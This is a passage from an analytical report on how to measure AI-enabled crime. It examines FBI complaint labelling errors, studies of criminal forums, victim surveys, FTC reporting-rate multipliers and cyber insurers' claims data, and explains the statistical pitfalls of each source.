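Medical researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and their standard correction works here as well. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of complaints about AI-enabled crimes that the FBI labels as AI-related. Specificity is the share of complaints about other crimes that it correctly leaves without the label. The labelled complaints are a mixture of correct and false labels:

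observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed share is 2.2%. Suppose one in five victims of an AI-enabled crime mentions AI, a sensitivity of 20%. The true share then depends on the specificity, which is the proportion of victims of other crimes who don't mention AI. If specificity is 98%, the true share is (0.0222 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.2%. If it is 99.8%, the true share is about 10%.

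The FBI would publish the same figure, 22,364 AI-related complaints, in both cases. In the first case, about 12,200 complaints concern AI-enabled crimes, but only 2,400 of them are labeled AI-related. The other 19,900 complaints with that label, 89% of the published figure, don't involve offenders using AI. In the second case, about 102,800 complaints concern AI-enabled crimes, and only 8% of the labels are false.

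The table below repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2% | 30% | 42% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

The true share of AI-enabled crimes among the complaints could therefore be anything from 0.5% to 42%, and none of these assumptions is absurd. Specificity matters so much because ordinary crimes are so numerous. Wrongly labeling 2% of a million complaints as AI-enabled would produce 20,000 false positives, almost the entire count.

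In the FBI's table, only 0.4% of phishing complaints refer to AI, so the false-label rate for phishing can't be much above 0.4%. The rate can average 2% across all complaints only if false labels are concentrated in other categories, mainly investment fraud and complaints with no listed type.

For investment fraud, that is quite plausible, since 84% of the FBI's investment complaints involved cryptocurrency. If 17% of cryptocurrency scams claim to sell AI products, as in TRM Labs' data, and a third of the people who fell for such products mentioned them, nearly 6% of complaints about cryptocurrency scams would refer to AI for that reason alone. This is close to the FBI's figure of 6.0% for investment fraud as a whole. The match may be a coincidence, because the 17% is a share of scams, not victims, but the category with the most AI-related losses could also have the most false labels.

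Sensitivity is just as uncertain, and 20% may be too high for written fraud. Barracuda and its partners found that AI wrote 14% of the emails behind business email compromise. If that figure is right, and all 135 of the FBI's labels in that category were correct, then only about 4% of the victims of AI-written emails mentioned AI. The comparison is rough, because Barracuda counted attempts that its software caught, while the FBI's complaints mostly come from people who had no such software or whose software missed the email.

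Using the email researchers' method, the FBI could test its rule on complaints from, say, 2019, when few criminals had access to generative AI. Nearly every complaint that qualified would be mislabeled. The resulting error rate would still be lower than today's, because people now talk about AI far more than they did in 2019 and scammers mention it in ads for far more fake investments.

Even if both rates were known exactly, they would give only the share of complaints that involve AI-enabled crimes. Extending that figure to all crimes also requires an estimate of how many victims report.

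### What offenders tell each other

Offenders know whether they used AI, so researchers have also looked for evidence in criminals' own conversations. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, a manuscript submitted to *Global Crime*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied discussions from January to July 2025. They used a search tool from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs Paquette. They searched with a question about the malicious use of AI and kept 163 of the 12,707 threads it returned. These 163 threads contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, and the researchers coded them by hand.

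The researchers concluded that criminal use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity". Members mostly discussed ordinary commercial products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legal tools, and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which members considered more permissive, in 17. The researchers also counted 27 products made for criminals, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, but 21 appeared only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed several of them as scams or as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Members saw more promise in AI for fraud than for writing malware. The finding is easier to believe because Flare would probably gain more from an alarming result.

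The study is a poor guide to how common AI use is, though. Dupont and colleagues support their conclusion partly by comparing the small number of relevant threads with a pool of 692,333 posts. But they excluded discussions of AI-generated pornography and non-consensual intimate images, a type of crime in which offenders certainly use AI. They also excluded threads about automated cryptocurrency investing and long lists of free AI tools. They say these exclusions explain most of the drop from 12,707 threads to 163.

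In a larger study, Hughes and colleagues, all affiliated with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, searched the centre's archive of more than 100 million posts for words related to AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. AI saved time for people who could already program, but it did little for beginners, who were better served by ready-made scripts. It had made the most difference in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

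They later extended the data to July 2026 and found that forum members had adopted Claude for programming on a large scale from January 2026, when legitimate software developers were doing the same. Most used it for the routine code that an illegal business needs, not for anything specific to hacking. Dupont and colleagues' data ends before this change, so their description of curious experimenters is out of date, at least for programming.

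This kind of use is almost impossible to detect from outside. If an offender has Claude write the payment page for a service that rents out hacked computers, every crime committed through that service is arguably AI-enabled in the broad sense. But the victims never see the page, and responders investigating an attack have no reason to look for it. By mid-2026, AI may therefore have played a part in a large share of cybercrime while giving offenders little uplift, so people who call its use widespread and people who call it unimportant could both be right.

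Forum posts leave out a lot. The Cambridge data covers forums that anyone can join. Dupont and colleagues also had access to some that vet their members, but they warn that people may keep their most valuable methods to themselves. Many members also believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, which gave them a reason to be discreet.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming hacking, people would be selling tools and guides for it on the forums, as they have with earlier innovations, and there is very little of that. The argument works well for malware, which criminals can't buy from a reputable company, but is weaker for general automation. When members asked for AI bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use the AI companies' own products, so people could use AI heavily without anyone on the forums having something to sell.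 The researchers also suggest that discussion of AI-written articles declined because the method had started to work and no longer needed discussing. If so, a lack of discussion about other uses of AI isn't strong evidence that they failed.

Posters also exaggerate, and sellers of criminal chatbots have an obvious motive to do so. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions and complained about the media attention. Other sellers offer access to Claude that they don't have. An unknown number of contributors are undercover analysts from security companies or the police, who have to post regularly to stay credible. Attitudes to AI distort the record in both directions, because AI skills are in demand on some forums and using AI is embarrassing on others. One seller in Dupont and colleagues' data assured buyers, perhaps truthfully,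 that his code was not AI-generated.

Reading posts by machine at this scale isn't reliable yet either. Hughes and colleagues used a small language model to sort the threads by, for example, whether AI had helped a member overcome a barrier or change how they worked. About 80% of the threads it selected were about AI and programming, but its more specific labels were almost always wrong.

Neither study connects a post to a particular crime, so neither can provide the sensitivity or specificity needed for the FBI's count. Police could estimate both from solved cases by comparing the prompts on offenders' seized devices with what victims said in their complaints. That sample would include only offenders who were caught and hadn't deleted their chats.

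## What surveys of victims can correct

Victimization surveys can reach people who never complained to the FBI or anyone else. Researchers contact respondents, so victims don't have to come forward on their own, and someone who would never go to the police may still answer an anonymous questionnaire.

A follow-up question about whether the victim reported the crime gives the reporting rate. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 adults in a survey say they lost money to fraud in the past year, and that 24 of the 500 complained to an authority. The reporting rate is 24/500, or 4.8%. Anyone who has only the authority's complaints can then estimate how many victims there were:

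victims = complaints ÷ reporting rate

Dividing by 4.8% is the same as multiplying by about 21, so a small error in the rate changes the result a lot. Because only 24 people complained, chance alone means the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.9% to 6.7%, which puts the right multiplier between 15 and 34. This range assumes that every respondent was honest and remembered perfectly.

### How many victims complain

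Anderson's 2021 analysis of several surveys by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), 2.6% said they had complained to a government body and 2.3% to a Better Business Bureau. The combined figure allows for overlap and rounding.

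These surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and the losses they recorded were small. In the 2017 survey, half of the victims who gave an amount had lost $100 or less, and three-quarters had lost $250 or less. Few people would report a $100 loss to a government agency.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large official household survey, found in the early 2020s that victims reported roughly one fraud in seven to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre. That is about three times Anderson's rate, but the two surveys cover different frauds and different places to complain. A researcher who applied the higher rate to American complaints would estimate about a third as many victims as one who used Anderson's.

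Surveys also depend on people remembering whether they complained. Raval, an economist at the FTC, used records instead. For nine of the agency's cases against companies, he checked which of the affected customers named in the files appeared in the FTC's complaint database. He found that 2.0% of customers had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. If the FTC is more likely to sue companies that attract many complaints, both rates are probably too high for fraud in general.

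### The FTC's estimate of total losses

The FTC uses Raval's rates to estimate how much money Americans lose to fraud, including losses that go unreported. Its database held $12.8 billion in reported losses for 2024. The agency divides the reported losses in each size band by an assumed reporting rate, and it does this twice, with different assumptions about the largest losses. The table below shows the calculation.

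| Size of loss | Reported | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $11.8 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $176 billion | ÷ 100% = $11.8 billion |
| FTC's total | $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The high estimate is more than six times the low one, and the whole difference comes from the bottom band. Losses of $10,000 or more made up 93% of the money that people reported losing, but none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large. The FTC therefore has good evidence on how often people report small losses, which hardly affect the total, but almost none on how often they report the large losses that determine it.

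The FTC calls the low estimate very conservative because it assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a complaint. Some people who lose their savings to a romance scam surely tell nobody. The total would be about $43 billion if half of the people who lost $10,000 or more complained, and about $67 billion if a quarter did.

A newer FTC report, from October 2026, estimates how much people aged 60 and over lost to fraud in 2025. They reported losing about $3 billion. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, gives the adjusted range as $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, while Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, puts the low end at $13.3 billion. This difference matters little because the top of the range is about nine times the bottom. As Novak points out, the report has no data on scams that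 used AI.

Reporting rates also differ between groups of victims. In 2024, 16% of reports about victims aged 80 or over came from someone else, such as a son or daughter. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Some of the worst losses probably become known only when a relative looks at the bank statements. A survey may miss these victims too, because a person too confused to notice a fraud won't mention it to an interviewer.

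The rates also change over time, sometimes for trivial reasons. The FTC cites research by Raval and another economist, Grosz, on a redesign that made the agency's complaints website easier to use. Complaints rose substantially, especially from older people. Anyone estimating fraud by applying a fixed multiplier to complaints would have concluded that fraud had surged.

### Scaling up complaints about AI-enabled fraud

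Mengesha and colleagues use Anderson's rate to estimate how many Americans lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes. They start from about 62,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 about cryptocurrency investment fraud, a type of crime that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. If roughly one victim in 20 complains, then:

62,000 complaints × 20 = 1,240,000 victims

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 850,000. Mengesha and colleagues have low confidence in these numbers. They warn that the surveys behind the multiplier are old and that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes. They decline to classify the trend.

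They are right to be cautious, mainly because the multiplier comes from a very different kind of loss. The 62,000 complaints involved losses of $7.28 billion, an average of about $117,000 each. The median loss in the 2017 survey was $100. People who lose a house deposit have much more reason to contact the FBI than people who paid $100 for a worthless product. If half of the victims complained, there were 124,000 of them, a tenth of the estimate. Multiplying the money by 20 as well would give about $146 billion for this one type of fraud, close to three-quarters of the FTC's high estimate for all fraud in 2024.

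Another mismatch has the opposite effect. Anderson counted complaints to any government body or Better Business Bureau, but the 62,000 figure covers only complaints to the FBI. The FBI and the FTC receive overlapping but different complaints, and AARP's *New FBI Report* puts total reported losses for 2025 at $20.9 billion for the FBI and $15.9 billion for the FTC. A victim who complained only to the FTC counts as having reported the fraud in Anderson's rate but may be missing from the FBI's figure. The share of victims who complain to the FBI must therefore be lower than Anderson's rate, so the multiplier should be higher than 20 for frauds of the same size.

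The trend is uncertain too. Complaints rose 48% between 2024 and 2025, but if the reporting rate rose from 4.8% to 7.1% over that year, the entire increase could have come from victims being more willing to complain.

Even a perfect reporting rate would not show how many cases involved AI. The 1.24 million are estimated victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which scammers can commit without AI, using stolen photographs and a script. The FBI found references to AI in 6.0% of its investment fraud complaints. If the same share of these cases involved AI, there would be about 74,000 victims of AI-enabled fraud. If nearly all the scammers used a chatbot to write their messages, the number would be close to 1.24 million, although most of those victims would never have seen a deepfake.

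The Consumer Federation of America has made a similar calculation in dollars. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales the losses reported to the FBI for 2025 up to $148.2 billion and states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The federation's *The Scam Economy* explains that the total is based on a multiplier of 7.1, which implies that victims report about 14% of their losses. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million of AI-related losses by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion.

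But the FBI's total already includes the $893 million, so the $148.2 billion includes the $6.3 billion. AI's share stays at about 4.3% after the multiplication because the calculation assumes that victims report AI-enabled and other crimes at the same rate. The calculation also carries over every mistake in the FBI's labels. If the FBI labeled a $100,000 loss to a fake "AI trading bot" as AI-enabled when no AI was involved, the adjusted figure counts it as $710,000 of AI-enabled fraud.

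The choice of multiplier also matters a great deal. The FTC's low and high estimates for 2024 are 2.4 and 15.3 times the losses in its database. Applying those multipliers to the FBI's $893 million would give $2.2 billion and $13.7 billion.

### One false answer

A survey could avoid these multipliers by asking people how much they lost. But in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley explained why loss estimates from such surveys are often worthless.

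Suppose a survey of 1,000 people represents a country of 200 million adults, so each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If one respondent wrongly reports losing $50,000, that answer adds 200,000 × $50,000, or $10 billion, to the national estimate. That is almost a third of the FTC's low estimate for all American fraud in 2024. The respondent may have lied, typed an extra zero, or included an investment that simply did badly.

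In many surveys such mistakes roughly cancel out. An opinion poll, for example, will record some supporters of each party as supporters of the other. Mistakes about losses don't cancel out in the same way, because a reported loss can't be less than zero. Most respondents lost nothing, so any mistake they make about the amount can only raise the total.

A larger sample makes the estimate more stable from one survey to the next, but not more accurate. With 10,000 respondents, each represents 20,000 people, so one false claim of $50,000 adds only $1 billion. But if one respondent in 1,000 makes such a claim, the survey will contain about ten false claims, which together still add $10 billion.

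Removing extreme answers, as statisticians often do, works poorly for fraud because the real losses are extreme too. Of the people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024, 13% had lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93% of the money. Among older people in 2025, losses above $100,000 made up 6% of loss reports and 70% of the dollars. Removing every answer above $10,000 would remove the false $50,000 but also most of the money people really lost. This problem is especially likely with investment fraud, where the AI-related losses in the FBI's data are concentrated. The FTC told a congressional hearing that the average loss in investment scams in 2025 was over $10,000.

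A very large survey could still narrow the FTC's range. In 2024, 5,125 of the roughly 80 million Americans aged 60 or over reported losing more than $100,000. If everyone who lost that much reported it, a survey of 50,000 older people should find about three victims. If only 6.7% reported it, the survey should find about 48. Those results are easy to tell apart, but only if respondents answer accurately. If one respondent in 1,000 wrongly claimed a loss that large, the survey would include about 50 false victims and would seem to confirm the low reporting rate even if that rate were wrong. Interviewers would have to check each large claim, for example by asking to see a bank statement, which would be affordable with so few claims.

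This problem is worse in surveys of firms, and it arises even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose a survey samples 1,000 firms to represent a million, and one firm in that million loses US$26 million to a deepfake, as Arup did. That firm probably won't be in the sample, and the estimate of such losses will be zero. If it is in the sample, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the estimate will be US$26 billion. The average over many surveys would be correct, but a government usually runs only one a year.

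Counting victims is safer than adding up losses, because a false answer adds only one victim, however large the claimed loss. In the survey of 1,000 people, that one answer still adds 200,000 victims to the national estimate. That error matters little for a crime that affects 10% of people but a great deal for one that affects 0.1%.

### Asking about AI directly

A survey about AI-enabled crime can ask people what they fear or what has happened to them. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan, 2026) reports answers to the first question from the Australian Cybercrime Survey, which the Australian Institute of Criminology conducts each year among adult internet users. In July and August 2024, 10,335 people answered the main survey, and 6,292 of them also answered questions about AI. The institute recruited them from research panels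 and used quotas for age, sex and place of residence. It also weighted the answers, because people who join such panels tend to be highly educated and use the internet often.

About half of the respondents (49.7%) were worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI, and 18.7% thought it likely to happen to them within 12 months. When asked about 18 specific misuses, they most often expected someone to use AI to track their location or that of someone they knew (45.5%), or to crack a password (44.5%). Fewer (38.7%) expected a criminal to impersonate them, or someone they knew, to get money or information from their contacts.

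None of these figures measures how many people were victims. The 18.7% is a forecast by people who, in the researchers' view, probably overestimate their risk, so "one in five Australians hit by AI crime" would be a misquotation. The survey's main part did ask about experience, and 2.9% of respondents said that someone had stalked or harassed them online in the previous 12 months. That question differs from the one about tracking, which covered acquaintances and set no time limit, but the gap is a reason not to use forecasts as a substitute for reported experience.

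People at greater risk may not even be more afraid. Respondents who used more than three AI apps were less worried about AI-enabled crime than those who used fewer, although earlier Australian research found that confident and frequent internet users are more likely to fall victim to cybercrime. Older respondents were less likely than younger ones to think many of the misuses were common, but more likely to expect them to happen to themselves or someone they knew.

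Voce and colleagues also cite a survey by Umbach and others that did cover people's own experience. Of 1,651 Australian adults, 3.7% said that someone had created, posted or threatened to post deepfake pornography of them. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 2.8% to 4.6%. This is one of the few AI-enabled crimes that suits a survey, because people who see themselves in a sexual video they never made know it is fake. But the survey can't count people who never discovered the images, and some of the threats may have involved images that didn't exist.

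Surveys are much less suited to measuring voice-cloning scams. McAfee, which sells protection against scams, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries for *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023). It found that 10% said they had experienced an AI voice scam, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. McAfee combined the two into a headline figure of one in four. The combined figure can't be a victimization rate, because one victim whose 20 friends know about the scam could produce 21 positive answers.

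The one-in-ten figure is also hard to believe. It would amount to about 26 million American adults, yet McAfee ran the survey in early 2023, when convincing voice cloning had only just become easy for the public to use. Since listeners often can't tell a good clone from the real speaker, McAfee measured how many people suspected AI, not how many had heard a clone.

In the invented example of 10,000 AI-enabled crimes, people recognised the use of AI in 1,200, but only 180 of those became public, along with 200 ordinary crimes mislabelled as AI-enabled. Suppose victims who wrongly blamed AI reported their cases, and had them published, at the same rates as victims who were right. The 200 published mistakes would then mean that about 1,300 people had wrongly blamed AI. A survey that everyone answered honestly would find all of the roughly 2,500 people who blamed AI, but 53% of them would be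 wrong, the same share as in the published record. It would still miss the other 8,800 AI-enabled crimes or count them as ordinary ones.

Interviewers could get better evidence by asking victims what they saw or heard, such as a video call with a familiar face, a relative's voice or a message in flawless English, rather than whether the scammer used AI. Researchers could then estimate AI's share of each kind of case from other evidence. Interviewers could also ask how victims came to believe that AI was involved, to distinguish people who had read a news story from those whose bank or the police had told them. Surveys should make it easy to answer "don't know", since many victims don't know whether AI was used.

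Such a survey could also show how likely victims who suspect AI are to report, compared with other victims, a figure missing from the argument about hidden crime. It would only need to ask every victim whether they suspected AI and whether they reported the fraud. But the sample would have to be very large. If 5% of respondents had lost money to fraud in the past year and a tenth of those suspected AI, a survey of 10,000 people would find 50 such victims. At Anderson's reporting rate, two or three of them would have complained.

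## What insurers' claims records show

A defrauded firm may hide the loss from the police and the press, but it has to tell its insurer if it wants its money back. The insurer's adjuster then checks that the loss happened, which few surveys do. Because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold, it can also turn a count of frauds into a rate.

Insurers also give victims reasons to come forward quickly. Among clients of the American insurer At-Bay, 70% of those who reported a financial fraud within three days recovered some of the money, compared with 27% of those who waited more than 30 days, according to its *InsurSec Report 2026*. Coalition, another cyber insurer, offers clients a lower retention (the part of a loss they bear) if they report a fraudulent transfer within 72 hours, according to Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly*.

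Insurers measure frequency as the number of claims per policy, the definition in Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* put the frequency of business email compromise among Coalition's clients at 0.47% in 2025, and its share of claims at 31%. Funds-transfer fraud, in which criminals get a firm or its bank to send them money, made up another 27% of claims. That share implies a frequency of about 0.4%, or one claim a year for about every 240 policies.

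Neither the FBI's complaints nor the incident databases can provide such a rate. But the number of policies measures potential victims, not attempted attacks, so the rate can't show whether criminals tried more often or succeeded more often. Rates from different insurers are also hard to compare. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) gives 45.9 claims per 100 policies for the first half of 2026, about 30 times Coalition's implied rate for the whole of 2025. Resilience insures much larger firms than most insurers do, with an average revenue of $2.04 billion, and most of its claims cost it nothing.

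### What never becomes a claim

Claims records include only victims who had a policy. Cyber insurers mainly cover organisations, so the records contain little about romance scams or scams that clone a grandchild's voice. Firms that buy cover may also differ from those that don't. In Germany, the cyber losses of insured firms rose by around 70% over four years while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250%, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain*. Allianz, which sells cover, calls the difference a resilience gap. Some of it could instead come from losses that the policies didn't cover, or from inflated estimates of the total impact.

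Small losses drop out of the evidence next. Only 3.4% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026 had an incurred loss, meaning a cost to the insurer. Some policies also have a waiting period before they pay for lost business. An attack took the teaching platform Canvas offline at a critical point in the academic year, but Resilience received no business-interruption claims for it because the outage was shorter than the usual waiting periods.

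Coalition says many businesses hesitate to report a suspected attack because they want to investigate it themselves and avoid a claim. One likely reason for avoiding a claim is fear of a higher premium at renewal.

A count of cyber claims alone may also miss deepfake frauds. Cyber policies often require a failure of network security, as the law firm Kennedys points out in *Deepfake deception*, so a loss from an impersonation may belong under a crime policy instead. Arup's loss would be a good example, since the criminals did not break into any systems.

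The claims that remain rarely show whether the offender used AI. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* sorts 10,402 claims by cause of loss, including ransomware, business email compromise, wire transfer fraud, phishing and staff mistakes, but it has no category for AI. A scam using a cloned voice would probably be recorded as wire transfer fraud, and one using an email written by a chatbot as phishing. Lawyers also make AI use harder to identify by keeping investigators' written findings from insurers.

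### The fake Johannes

One of the first widely reported AI-enabled frauds became public through an insurer. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary. The insurer, Euler Hermes, described the case to journalists but wouldn't name either firm. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had paid the claim in full (*Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case*, 2019). *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, notes that the case surfaced only because of the insurer's comments.

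The evidence that a fraud occurred is good. Euler Hermes accepted the loss and said the money had gone from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere. It also shared an email from the victim with the Washington Post, whose story the Daily Herald ran as *An AI first*. The victim wrote that the fake Johannes had demanded to speak to him while he was on the phone with the real one. According to City AM's *UK energy boss conned out of £200,000 in ‘deep fake’ fraud*, he later said that the two voices were identical and that the line went dead when he asked who was calling.

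The evidence that the criminals used AI is much weaker. Nobody recorded the call that led to the payment, and the insurer didn't know what software the criminals had used. The police investigation ended without identifying any suspects. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, believed the criminals had used a commercial voice generator. He tried one on his own voice and thought the result sounded real, which shows only that they could have cloned the boss's voice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wrote in a 2020 paper that the criminals had "apparently" used voice cloning, but the paper also noted that skilled impersonators can mimic voices without AI.

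A policy against fraud would presumably have paid out even if a person had mimicked the voice. If so, the adjuster had to establish that the money was gone but had no financial reason to find out how the criminals produced the voice. The AI Incident Database still lists the case under a title that presents AI use as fact.

The same lack of interest could hide real cases. Kirsch said that Euler Hermes had handled no other claims involving AI, but Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, told The Wall Street Journal that AI might have been used in earlier attacks without the authorities detecting it.

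### The claims reports of 2026

Three insurers that publish detailed claims figures treat AI in different ways, and none of them offers a count of AI-enabled crimes.

| Insurer | Data | Fraud | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | More than 100,000 policyholders | Funds-transfer fraud: 27% of claims in 2025 | No figure in its summary |
| At-Bay | More than 100,000 policy years | Financial fraud: 30% of claims in 2025; average theft $285,000 | No figure and no coding rule |
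| Resilience | Claims from January 2024 to June 2026; number of policies not given | Transfer fraud: 4.7% of claims and 9.2% of losses in the first half of 2026 | No losses from "AI-specific" attacks |

All three also sell or promote security services. At-Bay's chapter on financial fraud, for example, advertises its own email protection.

Even a client willing to disclose a fraud may have nothing to report about AI. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that 20% of funds-transfer frauds involved instructions that criminals sent straight to the bank. The client's employees never saw or heard the offender in those cases, so they couldn't know whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a cloned voice or a person with a stolen password.

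At-Bay, which analysed more than 6,500 claims according to FF News, attributes the continued growth in fraud to generative AI. Its own index doesn't fit this explanation well. With 2021 set at 100, the frequency of financial fraud was 140 in 2022, 155 in 2023, 156 in 2024 and 158 in 2025. So 40 of the 58 points of growth came in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that year. Frequency rose by about 2% over the last two years, when criminals had much better models.

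The average theft grew by 16% in 2025, which At-Bay attributes partly to better-crafted messages. But fraud became almost a third more frequent among its mid-sized clients, who lost $373,000 on average, compared with $208,000 for the smallest. A shift towards bigger victims would raise the average even if the messages were no more convincing.

Resilience has a narrow definition of "AI-specific" attacks, which covers attacks such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system), the exploitation of a model, or the misuse of AI agents. It found no losses from them in the first half of 2026. Yet it also describes a recent fraud in which the finance chief of a small financial firm joined an audio-only Teams meeting with the cloned voices of his chief executive and a well-known lawyer, and then wired money. This crime is AI-enabled in the broad sense but doesn't meet Resilience's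 definition. The theft would not have shown up in the losses anyway, because the insurer recovered all the money. Resilience doesn't explain how it established that the voices were clones.

The company sees AI's clearest effect in social engineering, whose share of losses rose from 17.7% to 85.3% in two years. A share can rise because other losses shrink, though, and Resilience publishes enough to check:

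losses from social engineering per 100 policies = claims per 100 policies × share of claims with a loss × average loss × social engineering's share of losses

| Half-year | All losses per 100 policies | Social engineering's share | Losses from social engineering per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $2.64 million | 17.7% | $0.47 million |
| Second half of 2024 | $2.52 million | 41.3% | $1.04 million |
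| First half of 2025 | $1.93 million | 46.9% | $0.90 million |
| Second half of 2025 | $1.22 million | 75.2% | $0.92 million |
| First half of 2026 | $0.73 million | 85.3% | $0.63 million |

Over the two years, losses from social engineering rose by about a third, while their share rose almost fivefold. From the second half of 2024 they fell by 40% as their share doubled. The main reason for the soaring share is that losses from attacks on clients' suppliers, 81.5% of the total in early 2024, almost disappeared. (The last row may be too low, because some recent claims could still become expensive.)

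The same arithmetic gives an average of about $32,000 per transfer-fraud claim in early 2024 and $31,000 in early 2026. Yet Resilience also says that each transfer fraud is becoming substantially more expensive, because transfer fraud's share of losses has roughly tripled while its share of claims has slipped.

Insurers disagree on how ransomware attackers get in. At-Bay traced 87% of its ransomware claims in 2025 to remote-access tools and none to email. At Resilience, extortion caused 73% of losses in early 2026 and social engineering caused 85.3%, so at least about 80% of the extortion losses also involved social engineering. The two insurers have different clients, and they may also classify claims differently. One may record only the login with a stolen password, as incident responders do, while the other records the trick used to obtain the password.

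Resilience was more cautious about AI in its report on 2025. According to Claims Journal (2026), the company claimed that AI had amplified social engineering to "unprecedented effectiveness", but added that attributing any given attack to AI was difficult.

### An incident index without claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, has contributors from academia, insurers and AI companies, and its lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance. The contributors think insurers are well placed to build detailed records, but say that insurers have tended to hoard data that might give them an edge in pricing. Claims can take a year or more to yield lessons, by which time AI has changed. Without technical logs, an adjuster has little evidence beyond the client's own account.

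The paper's incident index therefore relies on public data and contains no insurance claims. The aim was something like road deaths per mile driven. The index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that concern generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and on reports to an American child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on reports to the same centre
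- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI

By 2025 the index had reached 3.8, growing by roughly 100% a year. A similar index of AI use had reached 19.3, growing by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by 80%.

The companies' figures include harms that they prevented, and some of OpenAI's may count the same incident twice. The researchers argue that this inflates the incident index, so the true fall must be even larger than the index shows. As with vendors' growth rates, though, that follows only if the exaggeration grew. The researchers also suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, which would make the fall look too large.

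The true rate could have stayed level only if an incident's chance of entering the record had dropped by about 80% in two years, say from 10% to 2%. That would be a steep drop, so some of the improvement may be real. But the paper's one comparison within a single company is less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 and its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%, while the combined ratio fell by an average of more than half each year.

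The researchers say the incident index is a weak measure of how often AI goes wrong. It is an even weaker measure of crime, because it also includes disputes such as copyright lawsuits against AI companies.

### What new exclusions and AI cover will do

Many older policies never mention AI, so their claims records don't separate it out. Newer policies are starting to mention it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions. General liability policies cover harm that a client does to others, so these exclusions will have little direct effect on records of fraud against the client.

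Broader exclusions would distort claims records more. Coalition advises firms to check their policies for an "absolute" exclusion of AI. A firm with such a policy that was defrauded by phone would have a strong reason to report that the caller was an impersonator without mentioning AI. The law firm Fenwick expects some claims to be covered by no policy, so they might not appear in any insurer's figures.

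By contrast, AI-specific cover gives victims a reason to mention AI. Insurtech Insights reported that Coalition offers a policy extension that counts instructions sent by deepfake or other AI as funds-transfer fraud. Victims with this cover may be too quick to suspect AI, and a few may invent its involvement. Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026) reports that 36% of consumers said they would consider digitally altering a claim image or document, though Verisk sells tools to combat such fraud.

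Still, an insurer has a reason to investigate whether the offender used AI once a payment depends on it. Euler Hermes probably had no such reason in 2019. Coalition also suggests that firms ask whether their policy pays for forensic help after a deepfake or only reimburses stolen money. Forensic work covered by a policy could produce the evidence that claims records now lack, if somebody kept a recording.

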